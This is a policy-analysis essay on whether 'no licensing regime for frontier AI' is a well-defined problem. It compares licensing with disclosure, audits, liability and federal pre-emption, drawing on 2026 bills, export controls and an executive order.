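"The problem is that there is no licensing regime for the most capable AI models" has the same form as "There is too little shelter for homeless families." Under a licensing regime, a developer needs a government's permission before building or releasing certain models. Bardach did not apply his rule to AI, but an analyst who follows it would ask what problem the licenses are meant to solve and whether anything else would solve it.

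### Who has proposed licensing, and what the law requires

Some of the earliest calls for licensing came from the AI industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged US senators at a May 2023 hearing to regulate AI, and OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models that year, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Several members of Congress now want something similar. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would in effect require a permit to work on "advanced" AI, which a new federal department would define. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, 2026, would require approval later, before a developer releases a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026)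 describes it as a full licensing regime and compares it with two House bills, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government block dangerous models without such a regime.

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. President Donald Trump's executive order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in the section on this framework authorizes mandatory licensing. California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most capable models, but these cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

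In practice, the federal government has sometimes acted like a licensing authority. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. While the controls were in force, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. When the department withdrew the controls at the end of the month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "a license is no longer required" to export the Anthropic models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

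The Center for American Progress draws on these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, whose title states its conclusion. The Center, an advocacy group critical of Trump, objects that officials set the standards in secret and without explicit authority from Congress, but it doesn't oppose all government control over releases. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August and still had not published it by mid-October.

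Someone who complains that there is no licensing regime could therefore mean that the government can't stop a release, or that it can but follows no public rules when it does. A licensing law might address both complaints. Publishing the framework and letting companies appeal to a court would largely address the second but would do nothing about the first.

### Applying the two questions

If the problem is that dangerous AI models hurt people, a country could have a complete licensing regime and still have the problem. Officials might approve a model after tests that missed a dangerous ability. A license to release a model also does not cover models that a company uses only internally. The SAFE AI Act provides for tests before internal use, while the MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies to release.

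The trouble could also end, or shrink a great deal, without licenses. Developers might voluntarily submit to outside tests, or take more care because they expect to pay for any damage. The sentence about licensing therefore builds a solution into the problem. The European Commission's rule about missing policy instruments leads to the same conclusion.

Defining the problem as the lack of a licensing regime can also hide remedies outside AI law. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) discusses a 2023 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and explained how someone could obtain them. Reports like this contributed to proposals to register or license language models. Guha and colleagues found substantially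 similar pointers on Wikipedia. They suggested that if the aim is to prevent biological weapons, controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might work better than controls on models.

Their comparison with Wikipedia is out of date, because models have become far more capable since then. But anyone making a biological weapon still needs materials and somewhere to work, however good the model's advice is. An analyst who starts from "too many people could make a biological weapon" is more likely to consider the suppliers of those materials than one who starts from the lack of a licensing regime.

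Opponents of licensing sometimes make Bardach's point. In 2024 *Rules for Robots*, from the free-market think tank CEI, listed the licensing of advanced AI among proposals it associated with "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rule-making, in which governments adopt solutions before they understand the problem. That is a fair criticism of a badly defined problem, but it isn't evidence against licensing, which may still be the best alternative.

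### Two troubles the sentence may stand for

People who want licensing often worry about untested models. An analyst could define that problem as "The odds are too high that a developer will release a model capable of serious damage before outsiders have tested it." Others worry more about who pays, in which case the definition might be "AI developers bear too little of the cost when their models harm other people."

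Bardach would want numbers in the definition about untested models, so an analyst needs to know what models can do and how often developers release them untested. Tests of skills such as breaking into computer networks can help show what models can do. In his June order in the Federal Register, Trump told agencies to develop a way to measure models' cyber abilities, but the process is classified, so an analyst outside government may have to rely on published tests.

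A high score on such tests would be good evidence that a model could do serious damage, but it would help little in estimating the odds of an untested release. An analyst could estimate those odds by listing the most capable models released in the past year and counting how many had finished outside tests before launch. For the definition about costs, the useful figures would be the losses that AI models cause to third parties and the share that developers or their insurers pay.

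### How licensing compares with other tools

Guha and colleagues examine four tools: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. The table adds liability, which lets people harmed by a model make its developer pay, and the option of passing no new law. Nobody has measured what each tool would do by itself, so the entries are estimates based on how the tool works.

| Tool | Effect on untested releases | Effect on who pays for harm |
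|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Large, if the tests can detect the danger | Small, unless licensees must carry insurance |
| Disclosure | Small: outsiders learn what the developer tested | Small: victims get some evidence |
| Registration | Small: officials learn which models exist | Small: victims can identify the developer |
| Outside audits | Large if a bad result stops release, otherwise moderate | Small: audit reports may show carelessness |
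| Liability | Moderate: developers have a reason to test | Large, if victims can prove the cause and the developer can pay |
| No new law | Depends on voluntary tests and improvised use of other powers | Depends on existing law |

Licensing is a strong candidate if the problem is untested releases, but liability is the obvious place to start if the problem is that developers don't pay for the harm they cause. An analyst who has already defined the problem as a lack of licenses would miss this difference.

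Licensing could even make it harder for victims to get compensation, if developers could cite their licenses as a defense in court. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a federal regime for testing powerful models and said that compliance should not by itself confer immunity under state law (Anthropic, 2026). The SAFE AI Act combines federal standards with liability for unintended actions that models take against third parties. Liability has limits too. No company can pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, so preventing the worst harms matters more than deciding who pays for them.

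The estimate for licensing also assumes that a government could run the system. For any tool, Guha and colleagues ask whether the necessary technical methods exist and whether an agency could enforce the rules. They doubt that regulators can easily set licensing standards for a model without knowing what people will use it for. Their short version for policymakers, Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), warns that setting up an agency and its tests would take months or years. It adds that licensing could burden smaller developers, impede useful safety research and leave the market to a few rich companies. Many of these concerns also apply to the other tools.

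Some of what a licensing regime would need now exists. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had agreements to test leading developers' models before deployment, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. It is unclear whether the department has enough staff. Frazier and Rozenshtein discuss a draft of Trump's order with a 90-day review period, and cite a policy expert who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials using the full 90 days would have about six models under review at any time. The final order's 30-day period would reduce that to about two, but would give testers less time to find problems.

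A new law would also take time to have any effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem given how fast AI is advancing. The Commerce Secretary would, however, have emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

Outside audits can be an alternative to licensing, but they can also be part of it, as in the MONITOR Act, which would rely on independent organizations to check models. A license based on such a check can't be more reliable than the check itself, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors' methods are falling behind the systems. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. But the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing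 the audits, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. An audit that ends after a model's release may still be useful, but the public will already have had access to an untested model.

### "Nobody can stop a dangerous release"

An advocate of licensing can reply that the comparison with shelter is unfair, because a lack of authority can make AI more dangerous, while a lack of shelter beds doesn't make families homeless. Suppose testers find that a model can attack hospital computers, and the developer releases it anyway for fear of losing customers to a competitor. If no official can prevent the release, the missing authority is one of the causes of any harm that results. Just Security makes this argument about Trump's voluntary framework, which cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound."

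This is a good argument, and it turns the sentence about licensing into something close to a diagnostic definition, which an analyst can check. Several kinds of evidence would support it:

- Developers have released models after testers or officials warned them of serious danger.
- Officials wanted to stop those releases and had no legal power that would have worked.
- The releases led to serious harm, or nearly did.
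- Developers of highly capable models have refused to let outsiders test them.

The events of June 2026 are mixed evidence. The Commerce Department got two models withdrawn, so the government had some power to stop a release. But it used a power over foreign access, and a developer able to check its users' nationality might have kept serving Americans. OpenAI's cooperation over GPT-5.6 suggests that requests can be enough. However, OpenAI announced its limited release two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress reads those controls as an implicit threat to other developers. If that is right, the voluntary system worked because companies believed the government could force them to comply.

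The diagnosis would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if most dangerous releases involve models that nobody recognized as dangerous in time. Officials would then have no reason to use their authority, and better tests would do more good.

Even if the diagnosis is right, the government could choose among several remedies. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators have discussed letting the government block unsafe models and placing a legal duty of care on AI companies. Under either proposal, a developer could presumably go ahead unless officials objected, whereas a licensing regime would require their approval first.

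That difference matters most when officials are slow or a release is hard to undo. Delays in licensing would keep harmless models off the market, while dangerous ones could get through if slow officials had only a power to block. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, officials can't recall the copies, which strengthens the case for requiring permission first. For a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, a power to switch it off may be enough.

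A better wording of the advocate's diagnosis would be "No official has clear authority to keep a model from the public when tests show that it is dangerous." This still includes a supposed cause, which the analyst would have to check, but it leaves open what form the authority should take. It may also provoke less of the solution aversion that Campbell and Kay found. In May 2026, Trump postponed signing even the voluntary order after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, reportedly passed on fears that it could become a licensing regime.

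### The "patchwork" of state laws

People who want fewer rules for AI can also build a solution into their definition of the problem. In a July 2026 press release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, a supporter of the original FRONTIER Act praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state" patchwork. If the problem is that state laws differ, the solution is almost bound to be federal pre-emption, in which Congress overrides those laws and replaces them with a single standard or with nothing.

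The complaint about a patchwork of state laws fails both questions. Congress could impose a single standard that costs developers more than the state laws did. Without a federal law, states could reduce those costs by copying each other's wording or accepting reports prepared for another state. "Patchwork" may also exaggerate how much the rules on the most capable models differ. Three states had enacted such laws by October 2026, and all three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so a developer might be able to reuse much of its paperwork.

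A definition without the built-in solution might be "AI developers spend too much complying with state rules that duplicate or contradict each other." An analyst could find out how much they spend and whether obeying one state's law ever means breaking another's.

"There is no national standard" is slightly less restrictive, because it leaves room for Congress to set a minimum and let states go further. The phrase "no single national standard" rules out that option. A June 2026 draft bill would have overridden state laws for three years. Brad Carson, an advocate of AI regulation, objected that it would turn the floor set by those laws into "a federal ceiling," according to Roll Call (2026). Anthropic's framework suggests another option, overriding state law only for the functions that Congress takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risks.

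The Trump administration has continued to favor pre-emption. In March 2026 it published a legislative framework urging Congress to set a uniform national standard, according to the Hoover Institution. The Senate draft reported in September would also have overridden state AI laws. The idea has since lost ground in Congress. None of the three main bills under discussion in early December, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would pre-empt stronger state laws.

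Supporters of pre-emption have a reply much like the licensing advocate's. Developers can't easily build a different model for each state, so the strictest state may set the rules for the whole country, and people in other states have no vote on those rules. This is also a causal claim. It would be more convincing if developers had changed or withheld models nationwide because of one state's law, and less convincing if they had only filed an extra report in that state.
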